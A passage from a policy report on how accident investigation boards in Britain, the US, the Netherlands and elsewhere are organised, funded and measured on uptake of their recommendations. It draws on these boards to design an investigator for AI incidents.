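
The time it takes to train inspectors may matter more. The MAIB recruits qualified people with industry experience, who then have up to two years to earn accreditation and a postgraduate certificate in accident investigation. Its investigations took longer in 2013, when it had vacancies and a group of new recruits. In 2022 it lost more staff than usual, partly because some went back to industry. An AI body set up after a major incident should expect to be slow for its first two years and to lose some of its best people soon after training them.

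Recruits from AI developers bring conflicts of interest. An engineer who has just left a frontier developer may own shares in it, and one who hopes to join another may not want to offend it. Strict rules on shareholdings and on moving between the investigator and developers would make recruitment harder, but without them the findings would be easy to attack.

### Inside a ministry

A designer can place a board inside a ministry, set it up as a free-standing agency, or give one board every sector. RAIB and the MAIB are both inside a ministry, but a minister cannot tell either chief inspector what to conclude, and neither branch needs a vote by politicians to publish a report.

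The Department for Transport controls the money. According to MAIB's 2023 business plan, one of the department's directors general chairs a board that oversees the marine, rail and air accident branches and meets twice a year. The chief inspectors attend, as do the department's directors for air, rail and maritime, whose sectors the branches' reports may criticise. A published protocol sets out the relationship between the department and the branches.

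The MAIB's history shows how a ministry can weaken a board without interfering in any of its investigations. In 2011 a government spending review cut its budget from £4.1 million to £3.6 million, and its staff fell from 40 to 33 by 2012. In the same year a European directive widened its duty to investigate, and the number of investigations rose from 23 to 43. The branch then became more selective about sending out inspectors. Its budget did not return to the 2010 level until 2019, even before allowing for inflation.

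The same thing happened recently on a smaller scale. Under the 2023 plan, the branch was to receive £4.8 million for 2024–25, but its actual budget was £4.4 million. Cuts across the civil service then removed about 15% of its staff, some through a voluntary exit scheme. Andrew Moll, the chief inspector, wrote that a smaller branch would take on fewer investigations. Nothing suggests that anybody was punishing the branch for its findings. But a future government could make similar cuts to reduce the number of awkward reports, and its motive would be hard to prove.

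A review of the three branches in April 2025 made recommendations on how they should work and become more resilient. That summer the department was still deciding which to adopt, a decision in which the branches have no vote.

### The fight over the CSB

The CSB has the independence that the British branches lack, but it has been in more danger of abolition. President Trump's White House proposed abolishing it in every budget request of both his terms. The administration argued that the board largely duplicated what the EPA and the workplace safety regulator could do, according to Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*. That is partly true, since both agencies look into accidents and have staff who understand chemical plants. But neither can be expected to report freely on its own failings, which was the Senate's reason for creating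 the board.

In May 2025 the White House proposed giving the CSB only enough money to close down in the 2026 fiscal year. The House first allocated $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million. They settled on $14 million, and the bill passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). The bill also funded several large departments, so the votes do not measure support for the CSB alone. Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it covered. The money came with conditions, including a limit of three career senior executives, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026).

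Ten weeks later the White House again proposed no funding for the CSB. The board had to submit the proposal itself, and its *Budget Request FY 2027* contains two short paragraphs, one describing the board's work and the other giving its proposed budget as $0. According to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, a House bill would provide $8 million, a cut of more than 40%. Over the summer the two chambers passed rival stopgap bills in case they missed the October deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) gives their end dates as 4 and 11 December.

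Congress has refused every time to close the CSB, but the threats can still harm it. The CSB lists uncertain funding among its main difficulties, and a hiring freeze also stopped it from filling technical and supervisory posts in 2025. Experienced chemical engineers have good reason to avoid an employer that the president proposes to abolish every year.

#### Two members out of five

The more immediate danger is that the board will have no members. Three of its five seats are empty, including that of Catherine Sandoval, who left in July 2025. The terms of the remaining two members, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness* (2026).

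*The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2026) explains how the board's own rules limit what it can do with few members. With two members, a disagreement means a tie and no action. A single member could approve the budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation. If both members leave in February and the Senate has not confirmed anyone new, the investigators could keep working, but nobody could approve their findings.

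The CSB replies that the vacancies have not stopped it from doing its job. Its record supports this, because it cleared its backlog and published 22 reports in three years without ever having a full board of five. But a president can halt publication by nominating nobody, without dismissing anyone or asking Congress for a law.

Two rules would reduce this risk for a new body. The first would let members stay after their terms end until a successor takes office, as the NTSB's founding law does and the CSB's does not. The second would let the chief investigator publish reports when the board lacks members, much as the British chief inspectors do.

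In 2004, Congress made the EPA's inspector general responsible for reviewing the CSB, even though the CSB may have to criticise the EPA. Inspectors general are legally independent, and this one has argued in a report for a stronger CSB, so the arrangement has done no visible harm. An AI law should still not have a regulator's staff audit the body that investigates that regulator.

### A board without a law: the Cyber Safety Review Board

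In 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a board to study serious cyberattacks, modelled loosely on the NTSB. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022. About half its members were senior federal officials. The others came from outside government, many from technology and security companies, and kept their jobs while serving. The board had no founding statute and no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to volunteer information.

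The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known report, published in April 2024, concerned Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, after obtaining a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login credentials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft had cooperated with the review. It sells software and cloud services to the government, so a refusal would have been embarrassing. A company with no government contracts and a large lawsuit pending might well have refused.

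The outside members brought knowledge that the government would have struggled to hire, but they also worked for competitors of the companies under review. The deputy chair was a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft in email and cloud computing, so another member filled that role for the Microsoft review. Such substitutions work when members come from many companies, but only a handful of developers train the most capable AI models. Nearly every expert from one of those developers would be a rival of the company under investigation or a former colleague of its staff.

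In January 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. The department did not need Congress's approval, because Congress had not created the board. A statute would not have protected the individual members, but abolishing the board would have required a vote in Congress. A bill now in Congress would create a cyber and AI review board by statute.

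### Dismissing the members

A statute protects a board better than it protects the people who run it. By law the president may remove a member of the NTSB or the CSB for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman, well before his term ended. Brown sued, arguing that the White House had given none of those reasons.

The Supreme Court upheld limits of this kind in 1935 but has since narrowed them. In 2020 it struck down the job protection of the single director who ran the federal consumer finance agency. In May 2025 it let Trump keep dismissed members of two employment boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. It reasoned that the president can generally dismiss at will officials who exercise the president's executive power, with narrow exceptions.

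A board that only investigates and recommends has a better argument for an exception to the president's power to dismiss its members than a regulator that issues fines. The NTSB's argument is weaker because it also hears appeals against penalties on pilots and mariners. That is a reason not to give an AI investigator any enforcement or appeal work. Even a member with a strong legal case loses the post immediately on dismissal and may wait years for a judgment, so a new law should not rely on the courts to protect members.

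Brown's removal did not visibly interrupt the NTSB's work. The remaining members voted on the Baltimore bridge recommendations that November, and in a budget letter of April 2026 the chair described more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year. Outsiders cannot measure how the dismissal affected the members' willingness to criticise the administration.

The NTSB has also fared much better than the CSB on funding. Its annual budget grew from $129 million in 2023 to $145 million in 2025, and it received exemptions from the hiring freeze that left the CSB short of specialists. Its staff still fell from 445 to 416. The two boards have almost the same legal form, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps that many voters and members of Congress fly.

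Free-standing agencies face ordinary costs that a branch inside a ministry might share. The NTSB's headquarters lease is due for replacement, and the agency has asked Congress for $42 million to move, or 29% of its normal annual budget. Its chair warned that without the money it would have to cut safety staff significantly.

### One board for every sector

The Netherlands has a single independent board for almost every kind of accident. The Dutch Safety Board was set up in 2005 after two disasters that no transport investigator could have covered: an explosion at a fireworks depot in Enschede in 2000 and a New Year's fire in a Volendam café a few months later. Its remit also extends to software. In December 2021 it published *Vulnerable through Software*, a report on security flaws in products from the American company Citrix that many Dutch organisations used for remote work.

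The Dutch board treated the Citrix flaws as a safety problem for the whole country. It found that the government's cyber security centre knew of vulnerable organisations but did not warn all of them, because the centre understood its legal mandate to cover only government and vital services. An investigator limited to Citrix's engineering would probably have missed this. The board could take the case without waiting for parliament to create a cyber investigator, and could presumably do the same for an AI incident.

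Sweden also has one board, SHK, for shipping, railways, aviation, the armed forces and other accidents. SHK's *Report statistics* (2026) lists 17 investigations in progress in February 2026, including seven maritime, six aviation and two rail. The two reports SHK had published so far that year took an average of 12.4 months, about the same as RAIB's, but two reports are too few to compare speed.

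A combined board shares fixed costs across several types of investigation. Nearly half the NTSB's spending goes on functions outside its four investigating offices, such as its laboratory, lawyers and computer systems, and a separate AI board would have to set up its own versions of these. In a year with few AI incidents, a combined board can move staff to other investigations, while a separate body would look idle and risk budget cuts. A combined board is also harder to abolish, because closing it would mean closing the air accident investigator as well.

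An existing accident board that took on AI would have to divide its money and attention between AI incidents and plane crashes, and an AI incident that killed nobody would usually get less. The board's leaders may also know little about software. A separate AI office inside the board, with its own budget line and its own duty to investigate, would deal with much of this. In the United States, Congress would need to widen the NTSB's remit, because the board's current law covers transport.

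### Moving an investigator into the regulator

England is considering moving its patient safety investigator into a regulator, an arrangement that the founders of the other boards tried to avoid. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients without assigning blame, and the law protects what staff tell it in confidence. Its chair, Ted Baker, wrote in HSSIB's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* that the body had "firmly established" itself. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended transferring its functions to the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals, and ministers accepted the idea. The transfer requires an Act of Parliament.

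Dash argued that English healthcare had too many organisations issuing more recommendations than hospitals could follow at once. That is a fair complaint, and merging the investigators into the regulator would also save on management. But if the regulator's inspectors had missed warning signs at a hospital, the investigators would have to criticise their own employer.

HSSIB was still a separate body in September 2026, under an interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth. It had recently begun investigating hospitals' use of ambient voice technology, AI software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes (Taylor, 2026, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*). Benneyworth said the effects on patient safety were "not fully understood". England therefore already has a blame-free investigation of an AI product under way, but the government plans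 to end HSSIB's independence.

A board can be formally separate from a ministry without being independent of it. Ireland's Marine Casualty Investigation Board was separate from the transport ministry, but the law reserved seats on it for the ministry's top civil servant and the head of the office that surveyed ships. In 2020 the European Union's highest court ruled that this did not meet the EU's requirement for an independent investigator. Ireland has since replaced the board with a unit inside the ministry, much like the MAIB. The unit can be more independent than the board was if the officials who regulate shipping no longer have a say in its reports.

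The law could give HSSIB's investigators similar safeguards inside the regulator from the first day, including a separate budget and a ban on sharing interviews with the inspectors. But a nurse deciding whether to describe a colleague's mistake would still see the regulator's name on the investigator's badge, and might hold back, as some witnesses did after the Conception fire.

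## Making recommendations and measuring whether they are followed

An accident investigation board cannot order anyone to act, so what it achieves depends on how others respond to its recommendations. All four boards track the replies and publish figures on them. The usual measure is an uptake rate, the share of recommendations acted on, but the boards differ on what counts as acting. The rate ranges from 43% to 95%, depending on the board and the method of counting.

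### Writing the request

A recommendation is a request for a specific action to address a specific problem that the investigators found. The NTSB sends it to the public or private organisation best able to deal with the problem, according to the board's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*. An NTSB division helps investigators make each request "actionable, effective, and measurable".

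After one accident, many organisations may need to act. The NTSB traced the Dali's loss of power to a loose signal wire, whose label kept it from sitting firmly in its connector. It also found that the Baltimore bridge the ship hit lacked protection against large ships, and that the authorities had no quick way to warn the road workers on it. The NTSB sent 18 new recommendations to the ship's operator and builder, a connector manufacturer, a classification society (a private body that sets and checks technical standards for ships), the Coast Guard, the federal highway agency, standards bodies and the owners of other bridges.

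The wording of a recommendation determines whether anyone can later check that it was followed. In 2012 the NTSB asked the Coast Guard to make its post-accident drug and alcohol testing of civilian staff match a named federal regulation. This let the NTSB compare the Coast Guard's revised policy with the regulation, and in 2025 it concluded that the policy still did not require alcohol tests.

Vague recommendations are easier to satisfy. After two passenger trains collided at Salisbury in October 2021, RAIB looked at the equipment that automatically brakes a train approaching a red signal too fast. Network Rail, which owns the track, had adopted better rules for positioning this equipment but had not applied them to existing signals. RAIB asked it to review that decision. Network Rail did so and concluded that a nationwide programme would not be reasonably practicable, so it still applies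 the rules to existing signals only when other work gives it the chance. The rail regulator, the ORR, obtained the cost-benefit evidence and closed the recommendation, although RAIB is still concerned about the risk.

An AI investigator would also have to choose how specific to make its recommendations. A developer could satisfy a recommendation to "review its monitoring" with one meeting, whereas outsiders could check whether it had followed a recommendation to cut off its test machines' internet access. But investigators usually know less about the system than the people who built it, so a very specific recommendation may prescribe the wrong fix. RAIB reduces this risk by stating the intent of each recommendation, and the NTSB accepts a different measure if it meets the same objective.

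### Who has to answer

American law requires federal departments to respond to recommendations. The Clean Air Act gives the head of the EPA and the Secretary of Labor 180 days to answer a CSB recommendation in writing. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer one from the NTSB. Each must state whether the department will act and, if not, explain why. The duty also applies to the regulators inside the Department of Transportation, including the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which says in *NTSB Safety Recommendations* that it is "required by law to respond".

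Neither law requires companies, trade associations or standards bodies to reply, although many of the boards' recommendations go to them. In the Dali case, the transport law required a reply from the federal highway agency but not from the ship's operator.

Under the British marine regulations that applied in 2024, any person or organisation that received an MAIB recommendation had 30 days to reply with a plan for carrying it out or an explanation for not doing so. The MAIB writes directly to the recipients, who may be skippers, shipping companies, the maritime regulator or the Department for Transport, of which the MAIB is part.

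RAIB addresses most recommendations to the regulator, the ORR, but also names the "end implementers", the companies best placed to make the change. The law requires the ORR to make sure that these companies consider the recommendation and act where necessary. The companies must tell the ORR in detail what they have done or intend to do, and the ORR reports this to RAIB or explains why nothing has happened. A public body outside the railway that receives a recommendation replies to RAIB directly.

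Working through the ORR gives RAIB's recommendations the backing of a regulator with enforcement powers. But RAIB mostly learns about progress second-hand, and the ORR decides when a company has done enough, even though the ORR's own oversight may have contributed to the accident. This route also needs an established regulator. Where AI has none, an investigator would have to send recommendations directly to developers, as the MAIB does to shipowners.

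A legal deadline does not guarantee a reply. The MAIB issued 74 recommendations in 2024 and was still waiting for replies to six of them on 3 March 2025. Its last report of 2024 had come out 81 days earlier, so all six replies were probably overdue.

### What "closed" and "accepted" mean

A closed recommendation is one that the board or regulator no longer tracks, whether or not anyone carried it out. Under RAIB's categories, for example, the ORR closes a recommendation when it is satisfied that the company has considered it and has given evidence either of action or of a justification for taking none. A recommendation is open while work on it continues. The other categories cover companies that have not yet replied, companies whose replies are insufficient, and recommendations that have been superseded.

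RAIB made 219 recommendations from 2021 to 2025. By the end of 2025, 56.2% were closed, 29.7% were open, 13.2% were awaiting a response, and two (0.9%) had received an insufficient response. RAIB does not publish how many of the closed recommendations ended in a justified refusal, so the companies can have fully carried out at most 56.2%.

The age of the recommendations also affects the rate. Of those made from 2020 to 2024, all more than a year old, 67.9% were closed. Some take much longer to close. Three people died in August 2020 when a passenger train derailed at Carmont in Scotland after heavy rain washed stones onto the track. RAIB (2025) lists nine of the recommendations from that accident as still open at the end of 2024. Network Rail had done a lot of work on drainage and slopes by then, so a recommendation can be open even when work has been done.

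The MAIB counts accepted recommendations, and reports that recipients accepted 63 of its 74 recommendations from 2024 (85%). They had carried out 32 of these (43% of all 74) and promised to carry out the other 31. Of the remaining 11, recipients had accepted two in part, rejected three and not answered six. The acceptance rate is probably higher partly because the branch agrees recommendations in advance. Andrew Moll, the chief inspector, is concerned that some recipients will not commit to a date.

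Some promises to follow a recommendation are almost impossible to check. One 2024 MAIB recommendation was addressed to every owner, operator and skipper of British scallop dredgers and beam trawlers that use a chain in a particular quick-release mechanism. The MAIB counts them all as one recipient, but a single reply could hardly show what had happened on every boat.

The NTSB has the most detailed system, with five open categories and ten closed ones. The categories separate recipients that did what the NTSB asked, or something as good, from those that refused or never replied. If a recipient convinces the NTSB that the proposed action would not work or would create new problems, the board closes the recommendation as "reconsidered". Other categories cover recommendations made irrelevant by events and those replaced by newer ones. RAIB's single "closed" category does not distinguish between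 a company that fixed a problem and one that gave a good reason for not fixing it.

Even the NTSB's system is harder to use when a recommendation has several recipients. While any recipient's case is open, the NTSB gives the whole recommendation the most common status among the open cases. In the NTSB's own example, two of the seven recipients have finished the work, two have satisfactory plans, one has given an unacceptable reply, one has sent a reply that the board has not yet assessed, and one has not answered. The overall status is "Open—Acceptable Response" because satisfactory plans are the most common status among the five open cases. Anyone using the NTSB's database to check whether all seven had acted would have to look up each one.

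| Board | Headline figure | Recommendations covered | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSB | 88% closed | All 1,025 issued from 1998 to September 2025 | Includes refusals and requests that nobody answered |
| RAIB | 56.2% closed | 219 issued from 2021 to 2025 | Includes refusals that the regulator considers justified |
| MAIB | 85% accepted | 74 issued in 2024 | Includes promises that recipients have not yet kept |
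| NTSB | 82% carried out | More than 13,000 closed since 1967 | Leaves out every open recommendation, including those in dispute |

These figures can't be used to rank the boards. The CSB's recommendations go back to 1998, so most recipients have had many years to act, while RAIB counted some of its recommendations only weeks after issuing them.

### One record, three percentages

The CSB reports that it has "successfully closed" 902 of its 1,025 recommendations, which gives the 88% in the table, but it does not say there how many of the 902 recipients adopted. In a slightly earlier count of the first 1,019 recommendations, recipients had adopted 843, the CSB had closed another 48 because the response was unacceptable or never came, and 128 were still open.

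| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted, out of all recommendations | 843 ÷ 1,019 | 83% |
| Closed, out of all recommendations | (843 + 48) ÷ 1,019 | 87% |
| Adopted, out of closed recommendations | 843 ÷ (843 + 48) | 95% |

All three percentages are correct. The first is the best guide to how much has changed, although it counts a recommendation made last month as a failure until somebody carries it out. The second mainly measures how much of the board's paperwork is finished, because it rises as much when the board gives up on a recipient as when it persuades one. The 95% figure leaves out the 128 open recommendations, which probably include many of the hardest. A board could keep that figure high by never closing recommendations that recipients had refused.

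The closure rate also depends on how many new recommendations a board issues. In the year to September 2025 the CSB closed 51 recommendations and issued 25, which raised its rate from about 85% to 88%. If it had issued 100, the rate would have fallen to 82% with the same 51 closures.

A rate that covers a board's whole history also hardly changes. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), its cumulative acceptance rate stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008. The 82% it reports today is almost the same, although the older rate also counted satisfactory promises. The NTSB has closed more than 13,000 recommendations, so even if all 125 closures in 2025 had been refusals, the rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. A lifetime rate therefore cannot show whether companies and regulators have recently stopped accepting recommendations.

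### Which recipients act

Annual figures respond faster, but they are erratic. These are the NTSB's for 2025, which count a recommendation once for each recipient:

| Type of transport | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 17 | 8 | 68% |
| Marine | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| Rail, pipelines and hazardous materials | 24 | 0 | 100% |
| All other, mainly highway | 56 | 3 | 95% |
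| Total | 113 | 12 | 90% |

Aviation did worst in 2025, but six of its eight unacceptable closures were FAA refusals of recommendations from two groups, issued in 2019 and 2021. In the NTSB's longer record, aviation did best of the three. In the late 2000s, the NTSB's cumulative acceptance rate was 82% for the FAA, 76% for the federal railroad regulator and 73% for the Coast Guard.

Whether a recommendation is followed may depend more on the type of recipient than on the type of transport. In 2025, 36 of the 43 closures (84%) involving the Department of Transportation's agencies or the Coast Guard were acceptable, compared with 77 of 82 (94%) for all other recipients, including companies, states and trade associations. The federal agencies also had 197 open recommendations on which the NTSB considered their response unacceptable. Of these, 62 were with the highway safety agency, 60 with the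 FAA, 38 with the railroad regulator and 11 with the Coast Guard.

A duty to respond, then, does not make a recipient more likely to agree. The comparison is somewhat unfair to regulators, because the NTSB often asks them to write new rules, which can take years and affect thousands of businesses, while a company may only have to rewrite a manual. One year is also a small sample. But anyone designing an AI investigator should expect the requests that matter most to the whole industry, such as those for new rules, to be followed least often.

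#### Who does the grading

By law, the NTSB has to explain why it closed any recommendation to these federal agencies as unacceptable. It closed seven this way in 2025, and in six of those cases the agency that received the recommendation said it had already done enough. In one case, the NTSB had asked the FAA to remind its inspectors of the guidance on airlines going through upheaval, such as a merger or bankruptcy. The FAA pointed to a bulletin about the accident that it had sent to all its staff. The NTSB replied that the bulletin had gone out before the recommendation and had not stressed the guidance.

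If the agencies had graded themselves, their uptake rate for the year would have been 42 out of 43, or 98%, instead of 84%. An AI developer would have at least as strong a reason to grade itself generously. The investigator should therefore do the grading, as Canada's Transportation Safety Board also does. The Canadian board grades satisfactory intentions differently from completed fixes, which avoids the confusion over the MAIB's 85%.

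#### Changes that no recommendation asked for

Uptake rates leave out improvements that companies make before a board issues any recommendation. The NTSB calls these "safety actions" and recorded 356 of them in 2025, nearly three times the 131 recommendations it issued. Of the safety actions, 320 were in aviation, 18 in rail, pipelines and hazardous materials combined, and 13 in marine transport.

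Some operators made substantial changes after accidents. In January 2024, two gas leaks in Jackson, Mississippi led to explosions within three days of each other, one of them fatal. The gas company then found and repaired 2,206 underground leaks in the city. After a light rail train hit the end of the track at Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator cut the approach speed at end-of-line stations from 15 mph to 5 mph and installed devices that trigger emergency brakes.

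An investigation that prompts early fixes can make a board's uptake rate look worse. If a company makes the easy changes while the investigators are still working, only the expensive or disputed ones are left to recommend. A board could improve its rate by saving the easy requests for its final report, but companies would then make those changes later.

### Reports that take a year

The CSB's reports take somewhat longer than RAIB's average of 11.7 months. The four final reports it published in the year to September 2025 took 365, 387, 419 and 465 days from the first visit to the site, an average of just over 13 months. Three NTSB reports from the same year, on two rail deaths and a gas explosion at a candy factory, each took almost exactly two years.

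Averages like these cover only finished investigations. In July 2023 explosions at a Dow plant in Louisiana released more than 31,000 pounds of ethylene oxide, which can cause cancer. The CSB was still investigating in September 2025, after 26 months, so its average does not include the case. RAIB's figure for 2025 leaves out the head-on collision at Talerddig, because that report took 20 months and came out in 2026.

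AI developers replace their models much faster than this. UK AISI's hacking test in July 2026 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When the institute published its analysis less than three months later, it had also tested Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. An investigation that began that July and took as long as the CSB's would end between July and November 2027, when few people might still be using the models involved.

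A train fleet can last for decades, so a recommendation about its doors is still useful after two years. For AI, the recommendations that stay useful would concern how companies work, such as whether test machines can reach the internet, who watches the alarms and how long they keep logs. UK AISI's open internet connection, for example, would have been dangerous with any capable model.

The NTSB classifies recommendations that events have made irrelevant as "no longer applicable". An AI investigator would need to use this category carefully, because a developer could withdraw the model that caused an incident and ask for the recommendation to be closed, even though the next model had the same fault. The investigator should test the next model before closing the recommendation.

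#### Urgent advice and interim reports

Boards can warn people before the final report, as RAIB did after the Shap derailment. After the East Palestine derailment in February 2023, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the final report was 12 to 18 months away, according to Progressive Railroading, but that the board would issue an urgent recommendation at any time if it found something that needed immediate attention. The NTSB issues urgent recommendations when it believes action is necessary to prevent imminent loss of life, and it issued 14 in 2025.

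How quickly a board issues a warning depends on how soon the danger becomes clear. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB warned 37 days later that helicopters on one route flew too close to aircraft using a particular runway, and the Transportation Secretary acted immediately. In February 2025 a commuter train caught fire near Philadelphia. The NTSB made its urgent recommendations almost eight months later, after four more fires in the same type of railcar, two of which happened after the operator's first attempt to reduce the risk.

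The MAIB publishes urgent warnings as safety bulletins. It issued one 80 days after the fishing vessel Argos Georgia sank near the Falkland Islands in July 2024, killing 13 people, and has since published the full report. While investigating an accident in September 2021, it issued two bulletins on separate dangers and an interim report.

Investigators can use an interim report to tell the public what they have established before they finish the analysis. The tanker Apache and the fishing vessel Serinah collided off Scotland in April 2024, and the MAIB published an interim report a year later. The final report, *Collision between the crude oil tanker Apache and the stern trawler Serinah* (MAIB, 2026), found that neither crew had done enough to avoid the other vessel and that Serinah's crew had no formal navigation training.

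The CSB publishes factual updates before it finishes an investigation. For five of the investigations open in September 2025, the first update came 41, 49, 50, 54 and 107 days after the accident. A similar update on an AI incident could say which model was involved, what the agent did and which safeguards were off. Other developers could then check their own systems while the investigators worked out why the incident happened.

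Early advice can be wrong, and a company may spend money on a fix that the final report does not support. This is a good reason to keep urgent advice narrow, as the NTSB did near Washington when it addressed one helicopter route and left its other findings for later. But for AI, waiting for the final report is worse, because several developers may be running similar tests with the same weakness.

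### What an AI investigator should publish

The CSB issued 161 recommendations with its 22 most recent reports, or about seven per report. An AI investigator that finished six cases a year would therefore issue about 40. With so few, one refusal would change the annual rate by 2.5 percentage points, so the body should publish the numbers behind any percentage. It should also publish:

- The full text of every recommendation and reply, with the deadline and the date on which the reply arrived.
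- Separate totals for recommendations that recipients have carried out, promised to carry out, refused for reasons the investigator accepts, refused for reasons it rejects, or not answered. The investigator should check the first group itself, if necessary by testing the model again.
- Progress by year of issue, such as the share of the 2027 recommendations that recipients had carried out after one, two and three years. Old successes could not then conceal a recent decline.
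- Results for each recipient by name. There are so few frontier developers that an industry average would say little about any of them. Regulators should have their own totals.
- Changes that companies made during an investigation without a formal recommendation.
- The number of days from each incident to the first public account, any urgent advice and the final report, together with the age of every unfinished case. The NTSB already gives Congress a list of investigations that have taken longer than expected.

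The most useful measure may be how often the same kind of incident recurs. The NTSB's database records each time the board reissues a recommendation because a new investigation has found the same problem. An AI incident investigator could go further and report every incident that resembles one for which it had closed a recommendation. A repeat would give the investigator reason to check whether the first developer had actually made the change, whether the change had worked, and who else should receive the recommendation. It would not prove that the recommendation was bad, since the new incident might involve a different developer that never received it.

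## Three recommendations that went unheeded for years

An uptake rate gives every refusal the same weight, whether the board asked for a new form or for the removal of a hazard that was killing people. Three American recommendations, about trains, factories and boats, went wholly or partly unmet for twenty years or more. These cases are not typical, since recipients have carried out most of the recommendations that the NTSB has closed. The delays also look worse in hindsight than they did to the regulators, who could not know which of many warnings a fatal accident would prove right.

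### Automatic train control

On 20 August 1969 two Penn Central commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. The Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* attributes the collision to a conductor who missed, ignored or misread a signal to wait in a siding while the other train passed. The following year the NTSB asked the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), to study whether it was feasible to require automatic train control wherever passenger trains had to pass other trains.

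The modern version is called positive train control. A computer in the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed and receives information about the signals, speed limits and work zones ahead. It calculates the train's stopping distance, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) lists the accidents the system is designed to prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position.

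When the NTSB marked the 50th anniversary of its campaign in 2019, the Railway Age column *PTC's 50th Anniversary* mocked the claim. The sceptics have a point, because in 1970 the board had asked only for a study, and no railway could then have bought the modern system. But since the 1920s some American main lines had used simpler devices that stopped a train if its driver ignored a warning signal.

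The NTSB put train control on its first list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990, according to *A Brief Overview of Legislation and Regulation Leading to Positive Train Control*. In February 1996 a commuter train and an Amtrak train collided near Silver Spring, Maryland, killing eight passengers and three crew. The board then asked the FRA to require a control system on all tracks used by passenger trains. The FRA replied in 1998 that the answer was more affordable technology and a commitment by freight and passenger railways to act together. Acting together was difficult because American freight railways run trains over each other's tracks and many commuter trains use freight lines, so the equipment in a locomotive has to work with every track owner's system.

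The cost estimates also supported the FRA's position. In 2010, when the agency wrote the rule Congress had ordered, its analysts estimated that the rule would cost roughly $10 billion to $13 billion over twenty years and bring $0.4 billion to $0.7 billion in safety benefits. By those estimates, the railways would spend about twenty dollars for each dollar of harm avoided.

The accident record also suggests that the technology's benefits were smaller than its cost. NTSB (2021) counts 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that the technology would have prevented. They killed almost 300 people, or about six a year. When the rule was issued, the Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at about $6 million, so preventing six deaths a year for twenty years would have been worth about $720 million. Preventing the injuries, about 6,700 in fifty years according to Metro Magazine, would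 add to that, but probably not enough to match the cost.

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been sending text messages. Congress was already considering a rail safety bill, which became law within five weeks. It required the installation of positive train control by the end of 2015, whether or not the benefits exceeded the costs.

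The railways resisted the deadline, as DeSmog's *How This U.S. Rail Safety Measure Has Been Delayed for 44 Years* (2014) recounts. In 2015 several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and the most toxic chemicals rather than break the law. Congress gave them until 2018, or until 2020 if they met certain conditions. People kept dying in accidents of the kind the system prevents. In May 2015, before the original deadline, an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, and eight people died. Three more died in December 2017, when another Amtrak train derailed on a curve near DuPont, Washington.

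The railways met the final deadline of 31 December 2020, and two weeks later the NTSB closed its recommendations to three of them as acceptable. The three included CSX, which owned the track at Silver Spring, and Metra, a Chicago commuter railway where a train had derailed in 2003 after taking a 10 mph stretch at 68 mph. The law requires the system only on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic chemicals, about 57,500 of the country's roughly 140,000 route miles, so much of the network can still operate without it in 2026.

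### Combustible dust

Many ordinary powders, including sugar, flour, sawdust and some metals, can explode when a spark ignites a cloud of them. The first explosion is often small, but it shakes loose dust that has settled on beams and pipes, sometimes over years, and this larger cloud then explodes. These secondary explosions cause most of the deaths, according to a CSB fact sheet quoted by Safety+Health. Regular cleaning is therefore one of the main precautions.

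Three dust explosions in 2003, in North Carolina, Kentucky and Indiana, killed 14 workers. The CSB investigated all three and then looked for others. Its study, published on 9 November 2006, found 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005. They killed 119 workers and injured 718, and the CSB records that they happened in 44 states and many industries.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, had issued a dust rule for grain elevators in 1987 but had none for factories in general. The CSB asked it to write one. EHS Today's *CSB Urges OSHA to Issue Dust Standard* lists three smaller requests in the same report: dust warnings in the rule on labelling hazardous materials, training for inspectors, and a national inspection programme.

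OSHA began the inspection programme in October 2007 and later revised the labelling rule, which the CSB accepted. It put off the factory standard, arguing that it could already penalise employers under its housekeeping rules and their general duty to keep workplaces safe, and that it should first see what the inspections found. An uptake rate would count the inspections and the labelling change as two successes and the missing standard as one failure, although the standard was the main request.

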